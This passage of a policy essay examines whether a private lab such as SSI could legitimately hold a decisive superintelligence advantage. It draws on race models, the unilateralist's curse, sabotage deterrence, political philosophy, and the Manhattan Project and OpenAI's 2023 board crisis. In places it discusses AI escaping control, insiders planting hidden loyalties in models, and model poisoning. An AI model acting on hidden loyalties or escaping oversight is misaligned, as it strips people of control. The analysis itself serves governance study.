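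The 2013 paper also asks whether only those able to act should get a vote. Some people could have built the technology but stopped because they thought it was a bad idea, so counting only the remaining builders biases the result towards going ahead. Millions of others could not have built it but will live with the consequences. A vote among AI companies has both problems.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the best objection to a rule of deferring to others, which is that mavericks have done a lot of good. The rule seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones, or that humanity has been lucky so far. The objection seems weak for superintelligence. Later astronomers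 could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, but a laboratory that wrongly releases an uncontrollable system may not leave anyone the chance to correct the mistake.

Taken alone, the curse favours having as few projects as possible. But the model assumes that every agent is altruistic, which people who fear concentrated power doubt. Suppose instead that one laboratory owner in ten would abuse control of a superintelligence. If there is only one project, there is a 10 per cent chance that such an owner controls it. With ten projects, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one owner is bad, but the others have systems they can use to resist. Having more projects is safer if a bad owner would have to overpower the rest, but more dangerous if one system could do irreparable harm before the others responded. People who disagree about how many projects there should be often seem to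 disagree about which of these conditions holds.

### Racing and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals affect the care each laboratory takes. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Teams also feel enmity, *e*, towards each other. When *e* is 0 they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

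When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. Teams take less care when there are more of them (*n*) or more enmity between them (*e*), and more care when *μ* is larger, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

The model's most surprising result is about information. The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

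| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In most of these cases, knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes things worse, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. This gives SSI a reasonable defence of its silence, since rivals that can't see its progress have less to react to.

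But the lowest-risk row assumes that SSI doesn't know its own capability either, and it presumably has some idea. SSI can also see its rivals' products while they see nothing of its own, and the model doesn't cover that case. Real rivals can also guess, and after Baker's podcast remark they had a month of rumours to go on. A company that overestimates SSI might cut more corners than one that knows the truth. The curse paper gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German one and later decided he had overestimated the threat.

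Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity. In the table, halving the enmity among five uninformed teams cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20, whereas withholding information from five teams that would otherwise be fully informed cuts it only from 67 to 60.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* suggests that openness about source code and science could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives, but that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long term. SSI could now publish its safety methods and what it intends to do with a finished system, while keeping the rest of its research secret.

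The race model also gives a reason for letting one laboratory get far ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives the leader a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 1 lets it take every precaution. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on this kind of model to argue against tolerating spies, who shrink the leader's lead and increase enmity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, likewise argues in *the free world must prevail* that every month of lead will matter for safety.

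This result is uncomfortable for anyone worried about SSI, because a lead large enough to let its engineers take their time would also make it hard for anyone else to overrule them. The model includes only the risk of accidents, so a system that causes none counts as a success even if a tyrant controls it.

### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tried to weigh both dangers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They compared several Western projects with a single centralised one, which they expected to work closely with the US government. Their best guess is that centralising would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain this is and caution against being very confident that it would be good.

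One argument for a single project is that, with no Western competitors, it would face less pressure to skimp on safety. Pooling computing power could also extend the US lead over China, leaving time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Thieves would also have fewer security systems to break into, and the project would have the government's best protection.

Each of these points has a counterargument. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competitors have reasons to inspect each other's systems and publish safety work. China might respond to a merger by speeding up. A single project would also be a more tempting target for theft and might attract more serious attacks sooner.

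The authors see little case for merging on grounds of power concentration. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose malpractice, including any hidden loyalties that insiders had trained into its systems. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be further behind. Designers could add checks and balances, but a project could drop its own rules once it was powerful enough, whereas competition restrains a company regardless of its wishes. The authors had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough to stop a project from dropping its rules.

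They admit that their answer depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put existential risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many people in the field give. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept all their reasoning about power and still want fewer projects.

The note is about merging projects, which SSI doesn't propose. Its list of ways to stop a leading project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage is more useful here. Outsiders could oversee how the project trains and uses its systems. The project could also be required to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its strongest one. According to the note, measures like these could reduce the risk to very low levels if implemented well.

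SSI has announced none of these, and the straight shot rules out the second, since SSI would have no access to sell until the end. Weight-sharing would require someone to know how much computing power SSI had used. Such rules would probably bind SSI's competitors first, because regulators can see what they sell.

### Sabotage as a check

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would disable a rival's project that was pulling ahead. A rival with a vastly more powerful AI would be a threat whether it kept or lost control of the system, so other states would act before the system was ready. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It predicts that a government crash programme for superintelligence would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

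*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that sabotage could become the default if it is easy enough. Often the threat alone might be enough, because countries would restrain their own projects to avoid provoking anyone.

For this to work, a rival has to notice the project in time. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought very large projects might be easy to monitor but small ones designed to be secret from the outset would be hard to trace. The authorities might also miss the significance of what they saw, for instance if companies and academics resisted having their research treated as dangerous. SSI's existence is known, since it has a website, famous investors and a public deal for a large amount of computing power. But a foreign government can't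 see from outside whether the research works, which it would have to know before deciding to attack.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to sabotage. Bostrom and colleagues include cases where any one agent can spoil a project, and the same formula applies. If ten governments each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless project to be a bid for domination, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one attacks it. A secretive project gives them less evidence to judge by, so SSI's silence could make a mistaken attack more likely, though it also makes a justified one harder.

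An attack on a company in California would be an attack on the United States, which should make other governments hesitate. This may not deter the American government, which could inspect SSI or take it over without resorting to sabotage. For an American company, the confiscation Christiano mentions seems at least as plausible as anything in MAIM. Either way, a state acting in its own interest would reduce the company's control without giving the public any more say.

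### Where SSI stands

On the visible evidence, SSI is not close to a solo lead. Its competitors have far more staff, money and experience of running large systems. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, and the top place has often passed between companies. Open models, which anyone can download, have tended to follow the best closed ones within months. If capability doubles every four months, a competitor eight months behind has a quarter of the leader's capability. That gap would seriously harm the competitor's business, but it is far too small to give the leader control of the world.

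FutureSearch ranks SSI as the neolab with the most credible chance of challenging the leading laboratories, but its median forecast is that SSI will have only 0.29 gigawatts of computing power in 2028, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. It expects SSI to have the second most computing power of the six neolabs it compared. Even a tenfold increase leaves SSI short of the resources that a plan based on scale would need.

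SSI's chance of a solo lead therefore depends on a research advance that others can't see or copy. Grace's summary gives this idea some support, saying that a small team might add the last piece if most of the necessary insights are openly available. One of her readers noticed that open publication helps small teams more than large ones. SSI benefits from this more than most, since it can read everyone's papers while publishing none.

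Some people believe SSI has already found something. In August, Globes quoted a tweet by an unnamed senior researcher at the University of Toronto, who claimed that he had used a model from an unidentified, low-profile company and that it knew everything he had written in the last 15 years. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, reasoned that NVIDIA wouldn't have invested so much unless it was reasonably certain that SSI's work was promising. The tweet doesn't name SSI, so it's barely evidence. The investment is better evidence, but a supplier that expects to earn its money back through chip sales could invest without being confident in the research.

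If the advance is real, an invented but generous example would have SSI start a year behind the leaders, whose capability doubles every four months, and find a method that doubles its own every two months. SSI would catch up after 12 months and be eight times ahead after 24, provided that no competitor had worked out or copied the method by then. At the same pace, it would need nearly three and a half more years to reach Christiano's 10,000-fold ratio. A pivotal act might need a far smaller lead, and a method that kept getting faster would shorten all of these times.

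Two years is a long time to keep an idea secret in this industry. Gross, who was SSI's chief executive until mid-2025, knew its plans and now works for Meta, though he may know nothing of SSI's later work. NVIDIA has seen some of the research and supplies SSI's competitors. Alphabet has invested in SSI and owns Google DeepMind, a direct rival, although nobody has reported that Alphabet has seen any of the research. Competitors may also find the same idea independently, as often happens in science, or find a different one that works well enough.

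A solo lead for SSI therefore looks unlikely, but if it happened, the usual warning signs would be missing because public rankings include only models that outsiders can test. FutureSearch thinks people would learn of a leading SSI model through leaks and expert assessment. If SSI's method were doubling capability every month by then, each month of delay before the leak would double the lead others had to make up.

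## What would make such power legitimate? Arguments from political philosophy

A laboratory with a decisive strategic advantage would hold the kind of power that normally belongs to governments. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what gives a government the right to such power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out their main answers and the objections to each.

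Philosophers developed most of these theories for states. A bakery doesn't need a public mandate to sell bread, and SSI, which has nothing on sale, currently has even less power over strangers. But many philosophers now think legitimacy shouldn't be applied only to states. Allen Buchanan holds that an entity is legitimate if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power. That standard would apply to a company once it could impose its decisions on everyone else.

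### Consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can become subject to another's political power without consenting. He thought people give this consent when they found a state and can keep judging whether the state still deserves it.

A private laboratory would fail this test because only its staff and investors have agreed to its plan. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for releasing chatbots and pursuing superintelligence without asking the public. The article doesn't mention SSI, but its criticism would apply to SSI too, except for the part about chatbots.

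If legitimacy requires consent, hardly any government is legitimate. David Hume objected that almost all states began in violence. Some of Locke's defenders reply that people consent tacitly by continuing to live in a country. That is doubtful for a citizen who can't afford to move, and it couldn't justify a laboratory's power over the whole world, since nobody could leave.

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, argues that under certain conditions a refusal to consent doesn't count. A laboratory might borrow this idea to claim that nobody could reasonably refuse protection from a catastrophe. Estlund, however, uses it to explain why a democratic majority can bind the people it outvotes, which is very different from letting a company bind everybody.

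Thomas Hobbes's theory would make it much easier for a victorious laboratory to claim legitimacy. He thought that a promise to obey a threatening power creates a sovereign just as legitimate as one that people choose freely, provided the sovereign protects them. Some critics say that this hardly distinguishes authority from the mere exercise of power. Applied to superintelligence, Hobbes's view would justify whoever won, including the most ruthless competitor.

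### Fair procedure

Even if unanimous consent is impossible, people can still settle their disagreements fairly. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that citizens must actively take part in justifying the laws, not just silently accept them. Many later philosophers add that people will never agree on which results are good, so only a fair procedure can make a decision binding. Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. Thomas Christiano answers that democracy is fair in a special way because it publicly treats people as equals.

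A laboratory that decided alone would fail this test, however wisely it chose. It might try to pass by involving the public. But Erman and Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that tech companies may strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to democratise the governance of AI. In a public consultation, for example, the company still chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and whether to do what they say.

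Erman and Furendal (2025) argue in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that because AI affects everyone, its development as well as its deployment should be under democratic control. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) divide the problem of political legitimacy into what to control, who should have a say, and how to bring about legitimate governance. Who should have a say seems especially hard to settle for SSI. A vote in Congress would give Americans some control over the company, but a superintelligence built in Palo Alto would affect a farmer in Kenya just as much.

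The philosopher Seth Lazar has made a related argument about people who govern others through AI. He thinks good aims aren't enough. The right people must hold the power and use it by fair procedures, and the people they govern must be able to find out whether both conditions are met.

### Public justification

John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials therefore can't settle such basic matters by appealing to a religion or philosophy that other reasonable people reject. For example, an official could defend freedom of worship by saying that citizens are equals, but not by saying that a prophet commanded it.

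Sutskever has tentatively suggested that a superintelligence might care about all sentient life, including digital minds. Reasonable people disagree about whether digital minds can suffer, and how much weight their interests should have relative to people's, about as much as they disagree about religion. A company that built one answer into a superintelligence would impose it on everyone who disagreed.

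Gerald Gaus and others have proposed a looser version, in which people must agree on the decision but can have different reasons for it. A laboratory that used its system to cure diseases, and left everything else to existing governments, might meet this standard. SSI may well intend something like that, but it has given no reasons for any particular use that others could assess.

Critics of Rawls object that the test depends on who counts as reasonable. A narrow definition makes agreement easy to reach because it excludes the people who disagree. A laboratory that wrote its own definition could pass the test without persuading any outsiders.

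### Good results

Jeremy Bentham judged laws by how much they contributed to people's happiness. Joseph Raz offered a more careful modern version, in which an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A hiker who wants to get home alive has good reason to obey a mountain guide in fog, even without understanding each instruction.

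This is the most favorable test for SSI. A safe superintelligence could know more than any government about medicine or preventing war, and people who followed its advice might live much better lives. If they did, it would seem perverse to object only that nobody had voted for it.

Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that utilitarian versions of the test convince only the people who stand to gain. A system that made most people richer and a minority miserable could still raise total welfare, but the minority would have no reason to accept it. *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill's classic defence of freedom, shows another danger. Mill wrote that despotism was legitimate for "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. A laboratory that considered the public too ignorant to have a say would be making much the same argument.

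*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) warns that people who judge AI governance by its effects risk overlooking whether the procedure was legitimate. Judging SSI by its results also poses a timing problem. SSI can't show good results from a superintelligence until it has built one, and if the results are bad, it may be too late for anyone to withdraw SSI's authority.

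### Non-domination

Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republican political theory, offers the test that best fits the worry about a single project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that, in this tradition, people are free when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. The slave suffers less than he would under a cruel master, but he still depends on the master's mood, and learning to keep the master happy doesn't make him free.

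Pettit's concern is whether a person or group has the "capacity to interfere" in other people's affairs "on an arbitrary basis". A laboratory with a decisive advantage would have that capacity even if it never used it. Joseph Priestley made the same point about Britain's lightly governed American colonies in 1769, when he wrote that a power able to take one penny from the colonists could take their last. Sutskever and Brockman used the same reasoning in 2017 when they objected to giving Musk control of OpenAI.

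Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some think power isn't arbitrary if effective rules control it and everyone concerned knows those rules. Others think the people concerned must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse to return them that night without dominating her, because he answers to her for what he does with the keys.

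SSI could satisfy the rule-based version with a published charter, if the charter still bound the company once it had a superintelligence. That condition is hard to meet, because a court order restrains a company only while the company can't defy the court. The democratic version would require more, since the public would have to be in Andrea's position and SSI in Bob's.

Some critics think non-domination is just an obscure name for being safe from interference. They might ask what anyone would lose if SSI's leaders were almost certain to behave well. Pettit answers that a kind master is unlikely to interfere but is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce the master's power. Others point to parents, whose power over small children seems valuable. The comparison doesn't do much to justify a laboratory's power, because children grow up, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

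The republican test is more practical than it sounds because freedom from domination comes in degrees. An outside body that could block only SSI's most dangerous decisions would leave people less dominated than having no such body.

### Can people judge a ruler far cleverer than they are?

Tony Rost, who directs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence, combined several of these traditions into a framework with six dimensions. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applied it to an imagined superintelligent system with a limited role in government, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the role and would have to renew it periodically. Rost still expected failures of different kinds on every dimension.

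| Dimension | What it requires | What might fix the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | New political theory |
| Accountability | The system is open, answers questions and can face penalties | Mostly better technical tools |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest decisions | New political theory |
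| Subsidiarity | Authority stays at the lowest level that can use it effectively | Better institutions |
| Institutional resilience | One failure doesn't bring everything down | Better institutions |

Rost's main claim is that theories of government rely on the unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Rawls's theory requires citizens who can follow the reasons officials give them, Pettit's requires people who can tell when someone is interfering with them arbitrarily, and Raz's requires subjects who can judge an authority's record. Philosophers never had to state the assumption because every ruler so far has been human.

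Legislators can oversee a central bank even though most of them couldn't run one. With help from their own economists, they can check whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint someone else. These checks still work if the bank is secretive about its reasoning. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would weaken together in the case of a superintelligence, because all three depend on an overseer who can independently evaluate the system.

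People may be unable to follow the system's reasoning only because they lack the tools to see it, in which case better research could solve the problem. Or they may be able to see every step and still not understand, however much explanation they get. Rost expects the second situation, since a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of its advantage. But he accepts that his assessment would change substantially if the problem were only a lack of tools.

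An obvious objection is that a framework built from democratic theory will always reject rule by a superior mind. Rost replies that the framework isn't rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions. This reply is only partly convincing, because it shows that some human institutions can do well on the framework, but not that any superintelligence could.

The bigger difficulty in applying Rost's argument to SSI is that Rost imagines an AI system as the ruler. If SSI's executives controlled an obedient system, the rulers would be people whose motives a court or newspaper could understand, but they would be acting on advice that neither they nor the court could check. Rost's argument therefore applies only partly if the company keeps control, but fully if people choose to let the system decide.

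*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates existing arrangements on the same dimensions. The voluntary safety commitments of leading laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, failed on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and were "strained" on the other two. American regulation of medical devices that use AI scored "strong" on accountability and corrigibility, largely because the regulator can recall a device. Rost admits that the laboratories may have done badly because their commitments are voluntary, and that his cases can't separate this effect from that of their systems' capability.

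He was also the only rater, and he didn't rate SSI. But he usefully distinguishes two kinds of secrecy. If a company merely withholds information that outsiders could understand, forcing it to disclose solves the problem. Disclosure isn't enough when the company also sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, because nobody outside has the authority to act on what it discloses. Publishing everything would therefore solve only part of SSI's problem.

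### Principles for people inside the race

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. His *Principles for the AGI Race* turns similar concerns into eight rules for people in his former position. He prefers rules to calculating the best outcome each time because people inside a project can be misinformed or slowly influenced by their colleagues.

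His first principle is to seek authority for risky decisions that is "as broad and legitimate" as circumstances allow. This is less strict than the philosophers' tests, since it requires improvement where full consent is out of reach. At a minimum, he wants someone without a conflict of interest to take part. He distrusts people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He also distrusts those who have spent years trying to make a system safe, because they find it hard to think critically about the remaining danger.

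Saunders argues that secrecy is a weaker excuse than it looks. A project that worries about leaks should be able to describe a specific threat, and it can ask outsiders about hypothetical situations well before they arise. SSI could now ask a panel of outsiders what should happen if a laboratory had a working superintelligence, without revealing whether SSI itself was close to having one.

Saunders also tells people not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and not to give power to unaccountable people or structures. He says those who race should have an exit strategy, accurate information about their rivals and an honest estimate of how bad a rival's victory would be. They should also seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, and notice when they can no longer keep to their own principles. He thinks the safest default at that point is to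 leave.

A weakness of these rules is that the people they restrain also decide whether to follow them. An employee who resigns keeps a clear conscience, but the project loses one of the people most likely to object.

### The case for private development

A defender of SSI can point out that inventors don't normally need public approval. If Gutenberg had needed permission from everyone the printing press would affect, including the rulers and churchmen it would embarrass, he would never have got it. Free societies let people investigate what they like and deal with harmful uses by law. Mill thought the state could restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and nobody has shown that SSI has harmed anyone.

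This is a good argument for most inventions, including most AI. It was reasonable for Gutenberg not to ask people first because they could later compete with him, refuse to buy his books or pass laws about printing. If a superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, people might be unable to do any of these things. The defence therefore works much better if SSI becomes one AI company among many than if it becomes the only one that matters.

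Defenders can also argue that a careful group may do better than a reckless majority. Most voters know little about AI, and democracies have made terrible decisions. More importantly, stopping SSI may leave the technology to another laboratory that cares less about safety, rather than to a thoughtful democratic process.

The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives one way to test the claim about majorities. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that their errors are independent. If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, more often than a lone expert who is right 90 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. A defender of SSI has to believe that the public is in something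 like the second case. Real voters also share sources of information, so their errors aren't independent, and the large group loses some of its advantage.

Even if a group did know best, that wouldn't give it the right to command others. Estlund calls the assumption that it would the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost explains. A doctor can be right about an operation and still need the patient's permission. Expertise in machine learning also doesn't settle how much risk to accept for the sake of a cure or a richer future, because that isn't a purely technical question.

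If SSI is better than a reckless rival, that counts in its favour. Saunders suspects that some Western laboratories would be more responsible than others, but says the size of the difference is uncertain and could change. SSI's silence makes the comparison especially hard. Even if the comparison favoured SSI, it would only show that SSI should win the race, not that it would be entitled to rule afterwards.

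Emergencies can justify acting without permission. Someone trying to save a drowning child may take a boat without the owner's consent. Christopher Wellman bases the state's right to coerce people partly on a similar duty to rescue others. A laboratory could defend a pivotal act on the same grounds, and it might even be wrong to wait for a vote.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether decisions made without democracy could be legitimate in an emergency. The emergencies in question combine an enormous threat to people's lives, sufficiently robust evidence about what to do, and a democratic process that is failing to act. Superintelligence might pose such a threat. But experts disagree about how to make it safe, or whether to build it at all, so the evidence about what to do is far from robust. It is also hard to say that the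 democratic process has failed if a company has kept the danger secret, because voters and legislators have had no chance to act on it.

Emergency power also has to end. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to preserve the existing constitution, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost points out that this worked because the dictator's advantage was limited and other Romans could enforce their expectation that he would step down. Nobody could force the owner of a superintelligence to step down. Someone who borrows a boat to save a child still has to return it, and an emergency defence of SSI would have to give some reason to expect the company to give its power back.

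### Building a system and using it

A neater defence is that the right to build something is separate from the right to use it. A locksmith can learn to open every door in town without having the right to enter the houses. SSI could likewise build a superintelligence and let elected governments decide what to do with it. Its founders have said only that they want to build a safe one, and none of the tests of political legitimacy obviously forbids that.

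If this is right, all the tests above still apply to whoever decides how to use the system, and SSI would have no special claim to make that decision. Whether a company may do the research at all is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on the risks the company creates for others while doing it.

Research can be dangerous enough to need a justification even if nobody ever uses the result. Before the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Saunders says he could have accepted the test on that evidence, but he thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. With today's population of about 8 billion, that chance would mean an average of 8 million deaths.

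Truthdig describes a hypothetical fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces a new compound that might spontaneously detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would step in without waiting to see whether he planned to sell it. The comparison exaggerates how well anyone can estimate the risk from AI, but it explains why SSI can't defend its research just by pointing out that it has released nothing.

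For research this risky, Saunders wants independent people to review a case that weighs the benefits against the risks to the rest of society. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks wouldn't be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, but benefits ten times as large might be. He also ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. An argument that no independent person has examined comes second from last, so SSI's safety arguments would rank there if only its own staff have examined them, even if they are excellent.

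Building and using are also harder to separate for AI than for a bomb. An atomic bomb can stay in storage, but researchers have to run an AI system to find out what it can do. They may also want its help building the next version, which is already internal deployment. A company could honestly promise never to use its superintelligence on the outside world while running it all day in a data centre.

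Pettit's test makes the separation harder still, because a laboratory fails it by having the unchecked ability to use a system, even if it never uses it. A laboratory could avoid this by making itself unable to use the system without outside approval. It would have to do so before the system was finished, because afterwards its own goodwill might be the only thing making it accept the arrangement.

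### The tests applied to SSI

The table assumes that SSI has built a superintelligence and has a decisive advantage, with nothing else changed from what the public knows today.

| Test | What the public knows about SSI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Its founders, staff and investors chose the plan; its founding statement doesn't mention the public | Fails |
| Fair procedure | It has described no public role in its decisions; its board and voting rules are unknown | Fails on the public record; unpublished rules could change this |
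| Public justification | It has published no reasons for any particular use of the system | Impossible to judge |
| Good results | It has released nothing | Impossible to judge |
| Non-domination | It has named no outside body that could stop it | Fails unless an unpublished check exists and still works |
| Justification for risky research | It promises to keep safety ahead; NVIDIA, an investor, has seen some of the research | Impossible to judge; no independent review is public |

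## Who held control in past cases: the Manhattan Project, OpenAI and Anthropic

SSI may have rules for a finished superintelligence that it hasn't published. Those rules would matter only if people still followed them once a great deal of power or money was at stake. The Manhattan Project and OpenAI both reached that point. Anthropic hasn't yet, but it has published far more than SSI about who could overrule whom.

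### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its height, yet most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing it existed. The War Department put the money under vague headings in the army's budget. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House of Representatives its purpose, and a few senators learned of it in June. These leaders and senators got the funding approved without a debate.

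Harry Truman nearly found out about the bomb project while he was a senator. He led a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 Stimson asked him not to look into a plant in Washington State, and he agreed. Nobody briefed him when he became vice-president in January 1945, though his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had sat on the small group that oversaw bomb policy. On the evening of 12 April, after President Roosevelt died, Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive to Truman. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him a full briefing on 25 April, less than 15 weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

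The project was therefore secret even from the man next in line to control it. But it had a clear chain of command. Groves answered to Stimson and to the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, and they answered to the president. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, for example, and Stimson overruled him with Truman's support. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman had been less closely involved until then, because the order of 25 July let the air force drop further bombs as soon as they were ready.

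Stimson also set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise the president. It had no power to order the bomb's use, but on 1 June its members recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later changed his mind and asked that Japan be warned first.

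Scientists who objected had a much harder time reaching decision-makers. The Franck Report of 11 June, written by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island first and warned of an arms race. James Franck took it to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The Interim Committee kept to its recommendation.

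The physicist Leo Szilard tried to appeal directly to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues signed a petition dated 17 July, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail. They sent it through official channels, so it went to Groves, who held it until 1 August. Truman apparently never saw it. Many scientists at the Chicago laboratory shared the signatories' caution. In a poll of 150 of them that July, the largest group, 46 per cent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Only 15 per cent chose using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective.

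Orders passed reliably down this chain, but objections didn't reach the top because they had to go through the man whose project they might delay. The public also had little power to hold the project's leaders to account at the time. Americans re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that the bomb was being built, so they couldn't judge his handling of it until after the war. Scientists then campaigned openly against a bill that they thought gave the army too much influence, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy.

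SSI is secretive, as the Manhattan Project was, but its chain of command does not lead to an elected official, as Groves's led to Truman. An SSI employee who objected to the use of a finished system could write to Sutskever or the company's directors. An elected official could still intervene from outside the company.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was unusually powerful. It was the board of a non-profit that controlled the business, and investors couldn't elect or dismiss its members. OpenAI told investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. In November 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive.

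Sutskever testified about his part under oath on 1 October 2025, in a pretrial deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to those three directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted he hadn't checked some of it with the people concerned.

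On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

By Monday, most of the staff had turned against the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who testified that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way, signed it too.

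Many of the employees who signed had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale was in serious doubt without Altman. But the staff also had no proper explanation of why he was gone. It's impossible to say how many signed for the money, out of loyalty, or because the board seemed irrational.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before everyone else. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and the company told OpenAI's staff it had jobs for them too. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI and still lost nearly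 all its staff.

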